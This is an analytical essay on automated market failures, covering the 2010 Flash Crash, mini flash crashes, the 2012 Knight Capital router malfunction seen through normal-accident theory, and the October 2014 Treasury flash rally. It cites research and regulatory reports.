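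The early evidence about the crash was incomplete. In WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group said "there was no market manipulation". The account records could not have settled whether there was manipulation, because they cover only completed trades.

Spoofing may have helped drive bids away earlier in the afternoon. This is plausible because a spoofing program in Wellman's simulations could move the price when other traders learned from the order book. But Sarao switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and cancelling false sell orders should have made the market look less threatening. He probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but it is hard to see how he could account for the last few minutes of the fall.

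### What simulated markets add

Researchers can study the crash by changing one condition at a time, such as the seller, in a model of the market. In an agent-based model, each simulated trader follows its own rules, and their trades determine the price. Roy Hayes and colleagues built one for the E-mini in 2012, and Kirilenko and colleagues say its simulated data support the way they classify traders.

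Sandrine Jacob Leal and three co-authors simulated a market with both slow and high-frequency traders. Flash crashes occurred when the fast traders left wide gaps between bids and offers and crowded onto the selling side. When the fast traders cancelled orders more often, crashes became more frequent but shorter. This fits the quick recovery in May 2010, and it suggests that a rule against rapid cancellation could make crashes rarer but longer.

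Kirilenko and colleagues discuss an equilibrium model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang that identifies a different condition for a crash. In the model, being constantly ready to trade is expensive, so market makers choose to carry too little risk to absorb a sudden excess of sell orders. The price must then fall far enough to persuade them to buy more, which can happen without any bad news about the companies. The model predicts a deeper fall when the sale is larger relative to what market makers are willing to hold. On 6 May, the sale was more than ten times the intermediaries' combined limit.

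These models show that such conditions are enough to cause a crash, but not that they caused this one, since several different sets of rules can produce the same kind of price chart. The account records constrain the explanation more tightly because they limit how much each group can have bought and sold.

### How much to blame on the fast traders

There is no good evidence that high-frequency traders started the crash. They were net buyers in its early minutes, and their later net sales of about 2,000 contracts were small next to the 80,000 that fundamental sellers sold. There is more dispute about whether they made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2014 draft that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published abstract omits that claim and reports only that their trading pattern did not change during the crash.

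The evidence that High Frequency Traders contributed to the crash is that their selling was concentrated just before prices fell. On the three calmer days, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted a resting bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. They then made only 15% of such sales at the new, lower price. On 6 May the pattern was similar but weaker, as they made 39% of the last 100 sales before a drop, compared with 26% of all such sales that day.

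Slower traders who left bids in the book therefore tended to buy just before the price fell, which gave them a reason to bid less. This probably sped up the decline, but nobody can tell from the records by how much, because that depends on which bids the slower traders would otherwise have left in place.

The case against automated firms is stronger in the stock market, where many liquidity providers stopped trading at the same moment and left stub quotes as the only bids. But the evidence comes largely from interviews with those firms, which had reason to present their withdrawals as prudent.

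People decided that the mutual fund's sale would ignore price and time, and people had made a safer choice in the earlier sale. Comparing the two sales is the closest thing to a controlled test of those settings, although the market had not already lost more than half its bids before the earlier sale.

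## Price spikes faster than human reaction, 2006 to 2011

The Flash Crash lasted for minutes, long enough for some trading firms to stop their programs and trade by hand. Afterwards the data firm Nanex searched US share prices for smaller crashes and found sudden moves in single shares that lasted about a second or less. Researchers call these moves ultrafast extreme events, or mini flash crashes, although about half of them are jumps rather than falls. In 2012 a group led by the physicist Neil Johnson argued that they mark a point at which people drop out of the market and programs alone set prices. Later studies mostly attribute them instead to large orders meeting thin order books.

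### The data and the count

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched millisecond records of share prices on several US exchanges between 2006 and 2011. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

An event was a price move of more than 0.8% (40 cents on a $50 share) that took less than 1.5 seconds, with the price ticking in one direction at least ten times before ticking back. The search found 18,520 events, or about 15 a day according to *HFTs and Flash Events* (2019), a later study.

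Some of the moves were large. On 4 November 2009 the stock with the ticker ABK fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, and on 1 October 2010 SMCI rose 26% in the same length of time. Both prices quickly moved back.

The events were far more common in troubled markets. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined September to November 2008 and May 2010, four months that contained more than a quarter of all the events since 2006. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage that appear before a piece breaks off. It seems at least as likely that the financial crisis caused the events by making bank shares volatile and hard to trade.

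### A change below one second

The argument for a machine-only market is based on the sizes of the events. Large price changes over longer periods tend to follow a power law, so a change twice as large is rarer by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. Johnson and colleagues tested how well a power law fitted the sizes of all events that lasted longer than a chosen minimum duration, then repeated the test with a lower minimum.

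The power law fitted very well when the researchers counted only crashes and spikes that lasted more than a second. The fit broke down once they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds, or spikes shorter than about 950. They compared these thresholds with human reaction times: a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person needs about a second to notice a signal and act on it. They inferred that people and programs set prices together above these thresholds, and that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below them. Crashes might have the lower threshold because most traders own shares, so they react as fast as they can to a fall but less urgently to a rise.

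The match with human reaction times is suggestive but weak evidence. Events lasting 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900–1,000, so each reduction in the minimum duration added a lot of data. Tests of fit detect small departures more easily in larger samples, which could explain part of the breakdown. Johnson and colleagues say that other statistical measures show the same transition, but their data contain prices, not the identities of traders. A different kind of order becoming more common among the shortest events could also have caused the change in the pattern of prices.

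### Many traders, few strategies

Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model in which traders crowd into the same strategies. Every trader sees the same history of the last m price moves, each recorded as up or down. A strategy lists whether to buy or sell after each possible history. With m = 2 there are four histories (down-down, down-up, up-down and up-up), so each strategy has four entries. The model treats closely similar strategies as one, which leaves 2^(m+1) strategies, or 8 when m = 2. Each trader holds a few strategies, uses the one that has worked best recently, and stays out of the market if none has worked well enough.

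Traders with the same strategy act together even without any contact. *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game*, a paper on a closely related model, calls them a crowd and the traders who use the exact opposite strategy an anticrowd. Orders from the two groups cancel out. When there are few strategies, crowds are large and anticrowds tend to be small, because traders adopt strategies that have done well and abandon the opposite ones, which have done badly.

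*Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game* uses 101 traders as its example. With 8 strategies, each strategy has 12 or 13 traders on average, and the popular ones have many more. If 30 traders follow one strategy and 4 follow its opposite, together they send 26 more orders in one direction than the other. With 256 strategies, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders act alike and most orders cancel out. The table applies the formulas of Johnson and colleagues, assuming that each trader has two strategies and that nearly everyone trades at every step.

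| Traders | Moves remembered (m) | Strategies | Typical gap between buy and sell orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | 8 | 20 to 29 |
| 101 | 7 | 256 | 8 |
| 1,010 | 2 | 8 | 205 to 289 |
| 1,010 | 10 | 2,048 | 23 |

With only 8 strategies, ten times as many traders produce a gap ten times as large. When there are more strategies than traders, the same increase in traders only roughly triples the gap.

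A crash in the model is a feedback loop. Suppose many traders use strategies that sell after three falls in a row. Their selling causes a fourth fall, so the last three moves are still all falls, and they sell again. This continues until those strategies lose their lead over the others. The price then rebounds if enough pressure has built up behind the opposite history, three rises in a row. Otherwise it stays low.

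The model applies to fast trading only if fast programs have few strategies. Johnson and colleagues argue that they do, because a program that must act in milliseconds has to be simple and use little memory, while people add variety. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release, Johnson said that such programs "are more likely to start adopting the same behavior". This is plausible, and the funds of August 2007 had become alike for comparable reasons, but the study did not measure how many strategies real programs used. The model also allows a crash with or without a rebound, so it would be hard to refute with price records alone.

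In the model, a wider variety of strategies also makes the market safer. Adding traders with random strategies shrinks the largest price moves by up to about 30%, and adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies shrinks them roughly tenfold. These are only model results, and to use the second method a real exchange would first have to find out which strategies were popular.

### One order on one exchange

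Golub and colleagues blame the rules of US share trading instead. The same share trades on many exchanges, each with its own order book. Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules, generally prevents a trade on one exchange at a worse price than the best one displayed on another. But it protects only the best bid and offer on each exchange, not the orders behind them. A seller can therefore send an intermarket sweep order, which sells to the best bids on the other exchanges and, at the same moment, sells the remaining shares on a single exchange, however low its bids go.

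Suppose exchange A has eleven bids for 100 shares each, at ten-cent intervals from $50.00 down to $49.00. Exchange B has a bid for 100 shares at $50.00 and another for 5,000 at $49.99. A trader who wants to sell 1,100 shares on A must also send B an order for the 100 shares at its best price. The order on A can then fill all eleven bids, while the 5,000-share bid on B goes unused. The price on A ticks down ten times and falls 2% within milliseconds, which meets the definition of an ultrafast extreme event. The trader receives $54,450 for the 1,100 shares, $540 less than if 1,000 of them had gone to B's larger bid.

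Golub and colleagues attributed 67.85% of the 5,140 events in the four months they studied to sweep orders. They attributed another 4.64% to ordinary orders, for which the exchange had forwarded just enough to take the best prices elsewhere before filling the rest from its own book. They could not classify the other 27.51%. In one example, Goldman Sachs shares fell $1.89, or 1.6%, in less than 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008 and then immediately returned to their earlier price. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and all but the first were marked as sweep orders.

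Johnson and colleagues had argued that regulation could not be the whole explanation, because spikes were about as common as crashes. This argument counts against rules that apply only to falling prices, such as restrictions on short selling, but not against Regulation NMS, which leaves both bids and offers deeper in the book unprotected. A large buy order can therefore cause a spike just as a large sell order can cause a crash.

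The sweep-order mark also has limits as evidence, because it shows how a trade reached the exchange but not whether one trader made all the marked trades in an event. Several programs racing to sell could leave a similar record. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency traders, because the events were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send sweep orders directly. But brokers can send them, and brokers also trade for pension funds and other clients.

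Changes in the best bids and offers are clearer evidence of programs at work. In 38% of the events, traders cancelled the best displayed quotes before anyone could trade with them, and faster than the public data feed could report it. People cannot react that quickly, so these cancellations were almost certainly automatic. Trading also stayed more expensive afterwards, with the average gap between the best bid and the best offer across all exchanges widening from 0.24% of the price in the minute before an event to 0.58% in the minute after.

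### Could a person have caused them?

Nobody can step in during a 25-millisecond crash, but a person may still have caused it. In the example above, the trader could have spent an hour deciding to sell before pressing a button, and the exchange's computers would still have matched the order with the eleven bids in milliseconds. The speed of an event therefore doesn't show how long anyone took to decide on the orders behind it.

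Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for signs that a single large order had caused each event. In a crash, many small orders from programs should lower the best bid in many small steps, while one large order should lower it in one big step. They found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008 among companies in the S&P 500. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single step moved the best price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, one step was large enough by itself to meet the 0.8% minimum price change for an event.

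They concluded that most of the events need not involve feedback between programs. This seems right, but their time stamps were only to the nearest second, and they assumed that a large order had caused each big step, although the best bid also drops when buyers cancel their bids. About four in ten events contained no such step, so feedback remains possible in those.

The shares most at risk had many empty price levels in their order books. Goldman Sachs, whose book had such gaps, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had only nine.

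Some events came in groups, which isolated large orders do not easily explain. About 9% of the seconds that contained an event contained more than one. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, for example, eight crashes occurred in the shares of six energy companies within one second, on several exchanges. One trader may have sold a basket of energy shares, or several programs may have reacted to the same signal.

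Braun and colleagues also measured how far prices recovered. If a share falls from $50 to $49 and then trades at $49.80, it has recovered 80% of the fall. About a quarter of the events had recovered at least that much by the next trade, which is consistent with an order using up the bids on one exchange while better prices remained on others. But about 30% of the events had recovered less than a fifth of the fall after 30 trades, and this share stayed roughly constant up to the hundredth trade. Some of these events may have reflected a real change in what traders thought the shares were worth.

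### Thin order books in 2014 and 2021

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended this work to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of 2014 and 2021, using data time-stamped to the millisecond for 2014 and to the nanosecond for 2021. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, and nearly all of those were in American Airlines shares. The market was then in a short squeeze, in which rising prices force short sellers to buy back shares, pushing prices higher still.

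In both years, the gap between the best bid and the best offer tended to widen before an event began. The largest jumps in the best price came after relatively little trading, which suggests that exceptionally large orders were not the main cause. Events were most common just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. and after it closed at 4 p.m., when order books are filling up or emptying.

Henrichs and colleagues therefore attribute the spikes mainly to gaps in liquidity. On their account, traders cancel resting orders and leave gaps in the order book, and the price then jumps when someone's order to trade at the best available price executes across a gap. This happens in the same way whether people or programs cancel the resting orders or send the order that moves the price. The general pattern was similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although the mix of traders had changed. They conclude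 that interactions among high-frequency traders, or between them and people, do not appear to be responsible.

The evidence for thin order books is good, but it does not rule out trading programs as a cause of the spikes. Programs were already common in 2007, so the comparison has no period without them. Henrichs and colleagues also lacked full order-book data and could not see who had cancelled which order. A thin order book can itself result from programs reacting to the same price moves, as it did in the stock market in May 2010. If market makers' programs cancel their orders together after the same signal, their collective behaviour causes the shortage of liquidity.

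### Who traded

Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders set off the price shocks, but found that these traders made them worse by trading, on balance, in the same direction as the price. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers identify the events. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* similarly concludes that high-frequency traders use up liquidity when it is most needed, while slower traders supply it and benefit from the low prices.

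The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied shares in the FTSE 350 index of large and medium-sized companies from January 2014 to June 2015. The firms that appeared to drive the extreme moves were mainly those that trade on behalf of clients, sometimes with technology like that of high-frequency traders. This supports the view that such moves often start with an investor who wants to buy or sell a lot of shares. It also resembles the Flash Crash, in which the mutual fund's sale came first.

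Most of the 18,520 events are therefore poor evidence that a population of machines behaved in a way nobody designed. A large order and a thin order book can explain many of them, and the model of crowded strategies remains a reasonable but untested explanation for the rest. Researchers could test it with records that identify the sender of every order, including cancelled ones. If the model is right, the records should show many separately owned programs sending orders in the same direction within the same few milliseconds, with no single large order to explain them.

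There is much stronger evidence that people cannot intervene during such a move. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen of these events a day still occurred in US shares several years later, even after regulators introduced trading pauses for single shares. These events directly affected only one share at a time and did little damage to the wider market. A program that malfunctions for much longer than a second and a half can do far more harm, even when its owner has time to notice.

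## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: one faulty program

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began sending millions of orders that no customer had asked for. The malfunction lasted about 45 minutes, much longer than a mini flash crash, and senior staff saw signs of it as soon as the market opened, but the firm still lost more than $460 million.

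Most of the public detail comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against Knight. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Old code on one server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part.

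Knight wanted this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg also split up orders. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg could still send orders but would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

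The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A "yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

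### The morning of 1 August

The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. The e-mails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. An updated server would stop after ten purchases, but the eighth would keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

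While processing only 212 customer orders, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

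Knight had no procedures for such an emergency, and its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed incoming orders to start Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad update, but this version had been safe only while no orders carried the flag, and now they did.

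Knight lost about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. Its orders had moved many of the prices, so it had probably bought some shares at prices it had pushed up and sold others at prices it had pushed down. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in 2013. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

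### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes how the control room's indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They feared that another part of the system would overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the damage worse.

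Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one that complex, tightly coupled systems produce sooner or later, though not necessarily often, even when each part is well run. He argued that such systems will always contain some faulty equipment, design mistakes and human error, and that a few of these will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for. The people in charge usually assume something more familiar is happening and act accordingly.

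The theory sorts systems along two axes, one of which is interactive complexity. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a breakdown affects the next steps in ways that people expect. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in sequences that people did not plan and cannot see or understand at the time.

The other axis is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so directly that there is no time or slack to intervene. Coupling is a matter of degree. At Three Mile Island the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while operators of some other reactor designs had 15 or 30 minutes. These examples come from Perrow's chart, which is reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

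| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, so a mistake in one department rarely brings down another. A dam has little slack, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail.

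In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) class automated markets with nuclear plants as systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. The interactions are complex because US shares trade on more than 50 venues, where thousands of firms with different strategies and time horizons react to one another. The coupling is tight because programs respond to order books within millionths of a second and arbitrage quickly carries a price change from one exchange or asset to another.

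This seems right for the market as a whole, but less so for Knight's router. The router was tightly coupled to the exchanges, since its orders became trades almost at once. But its task was much simpler than running a reactor, because it only had to trade the number of shares each customer wanted and then stop.

### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and argued that good management can prevent most disasters, even with risky technology. Such organisations look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

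Min and Borch wanted to know whether trading firms could work this way. With colleagues, they conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also spent time at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning programs trade futures.

In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that linked Tyler Capital to its trading program. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. The program ran in the exchange's data centre near Chicago and could keep trading, but the firm could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and stopped the program with the firm's kill switch, although the firm had lost no money from the faulty connection.

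The process at Tyler Capital contrasts sharply with what happened at Knight, but it took almost 30 minutes, and Knight's malfunction lasted only 45. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a program that was actually misbehaving, but conclude that human procedures need automatic controls as a backup. They cite Paul Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons that the people who make an organisation reliable cannot help while a fully autonomous system runs without them. The system itself would have to be highly reliable, and Scharre saw no precedent for that.

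Tyler Capital also paid a law firm in 2018 to simulate a disaster in which several of its strategies interacted badly while its monitoring was broken. Engineers had to relax some of the program's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the real protections to be extremely strong, and Tyler Capital used the exercise to tighten some of its monitoring.

Evidence from one firm cannot show that these methods work across the industry. Tyler Capital saw itself as a leader in risk management and allowed the researchers to name it, so it had reason to present itself well. Min and Borch checked what the firm told them against internal documents and their own observations, but they say it had probably gone further than most firms. High-reliability research has a similar weakness, because many of its examples are public bodies with little competition, while a trading firm that spends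 more time on checks may lose business to one that spends less.

### A normal accident or a lapse?

Knight's failure looks somewhat like a normal accident because it required several decisions, none of which would have done much harm alone.

| When | What Knight did | Why it seemed harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on the servers | No order would start it |
| 2005 | Moved the share counter without retesting Power Peg | Power Peg was no longer in use |
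| 2012 | Reused Power Peg's flag for the new code | The new code would replace Power Peg everywhere |
| July 2012 | Missed one of eight servers | Nobody knew, and no orders with the flag had arrived |

If Knight had deleted the old code, kept the counter working or chosen a new flag, the missed server would probably have caused only a minor problem. The e-mails also resemble the warnings Perrow described at Three Mile Island, which made sense only afterwards, since a message that a function unused for nine years was disabled does not sound urgent.

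Even so, Perrow would probably have called the Knight incident a management failure. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures still combine unexpectedly. It excludes Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 2008 financial crisis because people had ignored warnings or neglected safety.

Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's group had none. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have found the server that did not get the new code and prevented the events. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

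Regulators who investigate an accident look for broken rules and usually find some. Perrow warned that investigators search until they find something that can pass for an ignored warning. His caution applies to the 97 e-mails, but it does not excuse Knight's failure to compare the shares its router traded with the shares customers had ordered. Knight did not need to foresee the Power Peg problem to know that the router should not trade far more shares than customers ordered.

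Perrow's strict test is also a problem for his own theory. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants, and the operator had left three backup pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. In 1981 Perrow considered such neglect fairly ordinary in complex industries and still called the accident normal. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) asked whether even this accident, the theory's founding case, fits. If a normal accident can involve ordinary neglect, Knight may qualify, but if it can't, very few accidents will.

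Knight's failure seems better described as a lapse, because cheap and well-known precautions would probably have prevented it. The distinction matters mainly because it affects what firms should do next. If the failure was a lapse, firms should delete unused code, test what remains, and have a second person check each installation. If it was a normal accident, these steps will make a repeat less likely, but some other combination of errors will eventually get through, so firms should limit how much damage a program can do before anyone understands what is wrong. Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, similarly summarizes Perrow's advice as reducing the potential for catastrophe and no longer adding fixes that make the system riskier.

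An automatic limit on positions would be useful under either diagnosis. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they grew steadily and the account's $2 million limit had blocked new orders, the router would have stopped within about a second. That limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute, and staff could then have looked for the cause.

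### When safeguards add risk

Perrow thought that having many safeguards makes accidents more likely, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. A backup can also make people overconfident. At Three Mile Island, one backup cooling system was so likely to leak radioactive material that staff avoided using it. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer sent plants new emergency instructions, which proved dangerous when another plant followed them. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

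Knight had a smaller accident of this kind in October 2011. It used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data to produce live quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to its recovery checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

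More warnings can also make each one less useful. Operators at Three Mile Island had to switch off alarms because so many were sounding. If Knight had turned every internal error message into an alert, staff might have ignored them. The SEC suggested building these particular e-mails into the monitoring system, which sounds easy partly because everyone now knows which messages mattered.

Perrow's worry applies more to some safeguards than to others. A rule that blocks all orders above a fixed total adds little complexity within a firm, and it does not require anyone to diagnose the fault.

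Simple rules can interact across a market, however. Min and Borch cite the automatic trading pauses of the Flash Crash to argue that high-reliability methods that help one firm can make the whole market less stable.

Min and Borch suggest that rules could require market makers to stay in the market longer, including in turbulent periods. Under standard agreements at the time, derivatives market makers at the London Stock Exchange had to be present for only half of a normal trading day. Requiring them to stay longer would conflict with the freedom to use a kill switch, as Tyler Capital did, so regulators would have to decide which faults justify leaving.

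### One faulty agent or many working ones

Min and Borch treat both Knight's collapse and the Flash Crash as accidents to which automated markets are prone, but the two had different causes. Knight's router was broken, which engineers could have discovered by sending it one test order with the flag set and checking whether it stopped. The router would have kept trading regardless of what other firms' programs did, as long as someone accepted its orders.

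The mutual fund's algorithm in the Flash Crash worked as instructed, and testing it alone in a calm market would not have revealed the danger. The failure arose from how the agents interacted, and no engineer could have fixed it by finding a bug in one of them.

The two kinds of failure therefore need different precautions. Testing, second reviewers and limits on each program guard against a faulty agent, and its owner can usually stop the failure by switching it off. When the failure comes from interactions between agents, switching some of them off can make it worse, and nobody owns the whole system. Preventing it requires testing many agents together, or market rules that give people and programs more time to respond.

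A failure that begins in one agent can also spread to others. Knight made more than 20% of the trades in each of 75 stocks whose prices moved by over 5%, and these moves may have triggered programs that follow trends or trade across related assets. The SEC found that Knight's trades contributed to the moves, but its order does not separate the effect of those trades from the effect of other firms' reactions.

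## The US Treasury market on 15 October 2014: who supplies liquidity under stress

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of US government debt jumped and fell back within twelve minutes, and nobody has found news that would explain it. Investigators found no giant order like the mutual fund's in the Flash Crash and no sign of a malfunction like Knight's. They did have records of who was offering to trade at each moment, including orders that never traded, which makes the episode a good test of the claim that automated firms supply liquidity only in calm markets. The records partly support the claim, because automated firms cut the size of their orders sharply. But they kept quoting, while dealers owned by banks at times offered almost nothing for sale.

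### Twelve minutes without news

The US government borrows by selling Treasury securities, which investors then trade among themselves. A security's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays, so the yield falls when the price rises. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When the yield on a ten-year note falls by 16 basis points, its price rises by about 1.4%.

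Staff from five official bodies, including the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the episode in the *Joint Staff Report* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015). They examined the futures market and the cash market, where traders buy and sell the securities themselves, and compared 15 October with 16 other days, four of them volatile.

Investors were already uneasy about Europe's economy and the spread of Ebola, and many funds that had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates were closing those bets. At 8:30 a.m. in New York, the government reported that retail sales excluding cars had fallen 0.2% in September, when economists had expected a 0.2% rise. Going by the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 2 basis points, but the yield fell by 11 in 25 minutes.

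Over the next hour the order book thinned, and between 9:30 and 9:45 standing orders for the ten-year note were about 20% of their average for that time of day earlier in the year. At 9:33:45 a buyer took 3,000 ten-year futures contracts, with a face value of $300 million, and another 2,100 were bought 22 seconds later. Sellers did not fully replace the offers these purchases used up.

The yield fell from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, then rose back to 1.99% by 9:44:35. Trading volume during those minutes was six to ten times its usual level. The yield ended the day at 2.14%, only 6 basis points below the previous close, after moving within a 37-basis-point range. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and each had major policy news.

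The investigators could not say what set off the move. Purchases as large as the two futures orders were common on the comparison days and usually moved the price very little. Funds closing their bets probably explain part of the earlier fall in yields, but no type of trader changed its holdings much during the twelve minutes.

The price may have turned because large sell orders came into view. Futures traders can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39, the price of the 30-year contract rose far enough to reveal several of these orders and then began to fall, although most of them never traded. Programs that read the order book would have detected a large supply where there had been very little, but the timing could be a coincidence.

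Programs also affected one another in ways that had little to do with the value of government debt. During the rise, 14.9% of cash trading in the ten-year note was between two programs of the same firm, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days, so the record volume overstated how much risk was changing hands. At about 9:34, a few firms that traded very little cancelled a huge number of futures orders far from the current price, which slowed the exchange's computers. Some programs monitor such delays and change their behaviour when the delays grow. Nobody knows whether the trading within firms or the cancellations moved the price.

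### Who kept quoting

Two groups, principal trading firms and bank-dealers, did most of the trading. *Joint Staff Report* (Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues), the agencies' slides on the investigation, describes a principal trading firm as one that invests its own money through automated strategies, usually very fast ones. A bank-dealer makes markets and trades for clients, and does more of its trading by hand. Many principal trading firms would count as high-frequency traders, a term the investigators avoided.

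| Ten-year note, cash market | Principal trading firms | Bank-dealers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading as the price rose (9:33–9:39) | 73.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of trading as it fell back (9:39–9:45) | 62.3% | 33.6% |
| Share of orders at the three best price levels, 9:33–9:39 | about 80% | under 15% |
| Share of orders at the three best price levels, 9:39–9:45 | about 65% | about 30% |

Principal trading firms protected themselves by posting smaller orders, but they kept the gap between their bids and offers narrow. In the futures market the average gap that day was 1.2 ticks, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. Bank-dealers widened the gap instead, and for short periods as prices rose they had few or no offers in the cash market. Most of their remaining orders there were bids, which were of little use when the market was short of sellers.

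The shares in the table overstate how steady the automated firms were. When the book holds a fifth of its usual orders, 80% of it is about a sixth of the normal total. These firms also accounted for most of the decline in standing orders after 8:30, since they normally supply most of the orders near the best price.

The effect on other traders depended on how much they wanted to trade. A small buyer could always find an offer close to the last price, but a buyer of $100 million of ten-year notes, which is not an unusual amount, would have had to pay prices far above the best offer. Still, the price never jumped between levels without trades in between, and unlike stock exchanges after the Flash Crash, the trading platforms did not have to cancel any trades.

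Automated firms also helped to push the price up. As a group, they sold heavily through resting offers and bought about as much by accepting other people's offers, so their combined holdings barely changed. The investigators looked at individual algorithms and found that most of the aggressive purchases increased a position the algorithm already had, so these were not hedges by market makers who had sold too much. Some programs were therefore making markets while others, trading on a similar scale, bought aggressively as the price rose. Trades between programs of the same firm suggest that some firms were doing both.

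### The case for automated market makers

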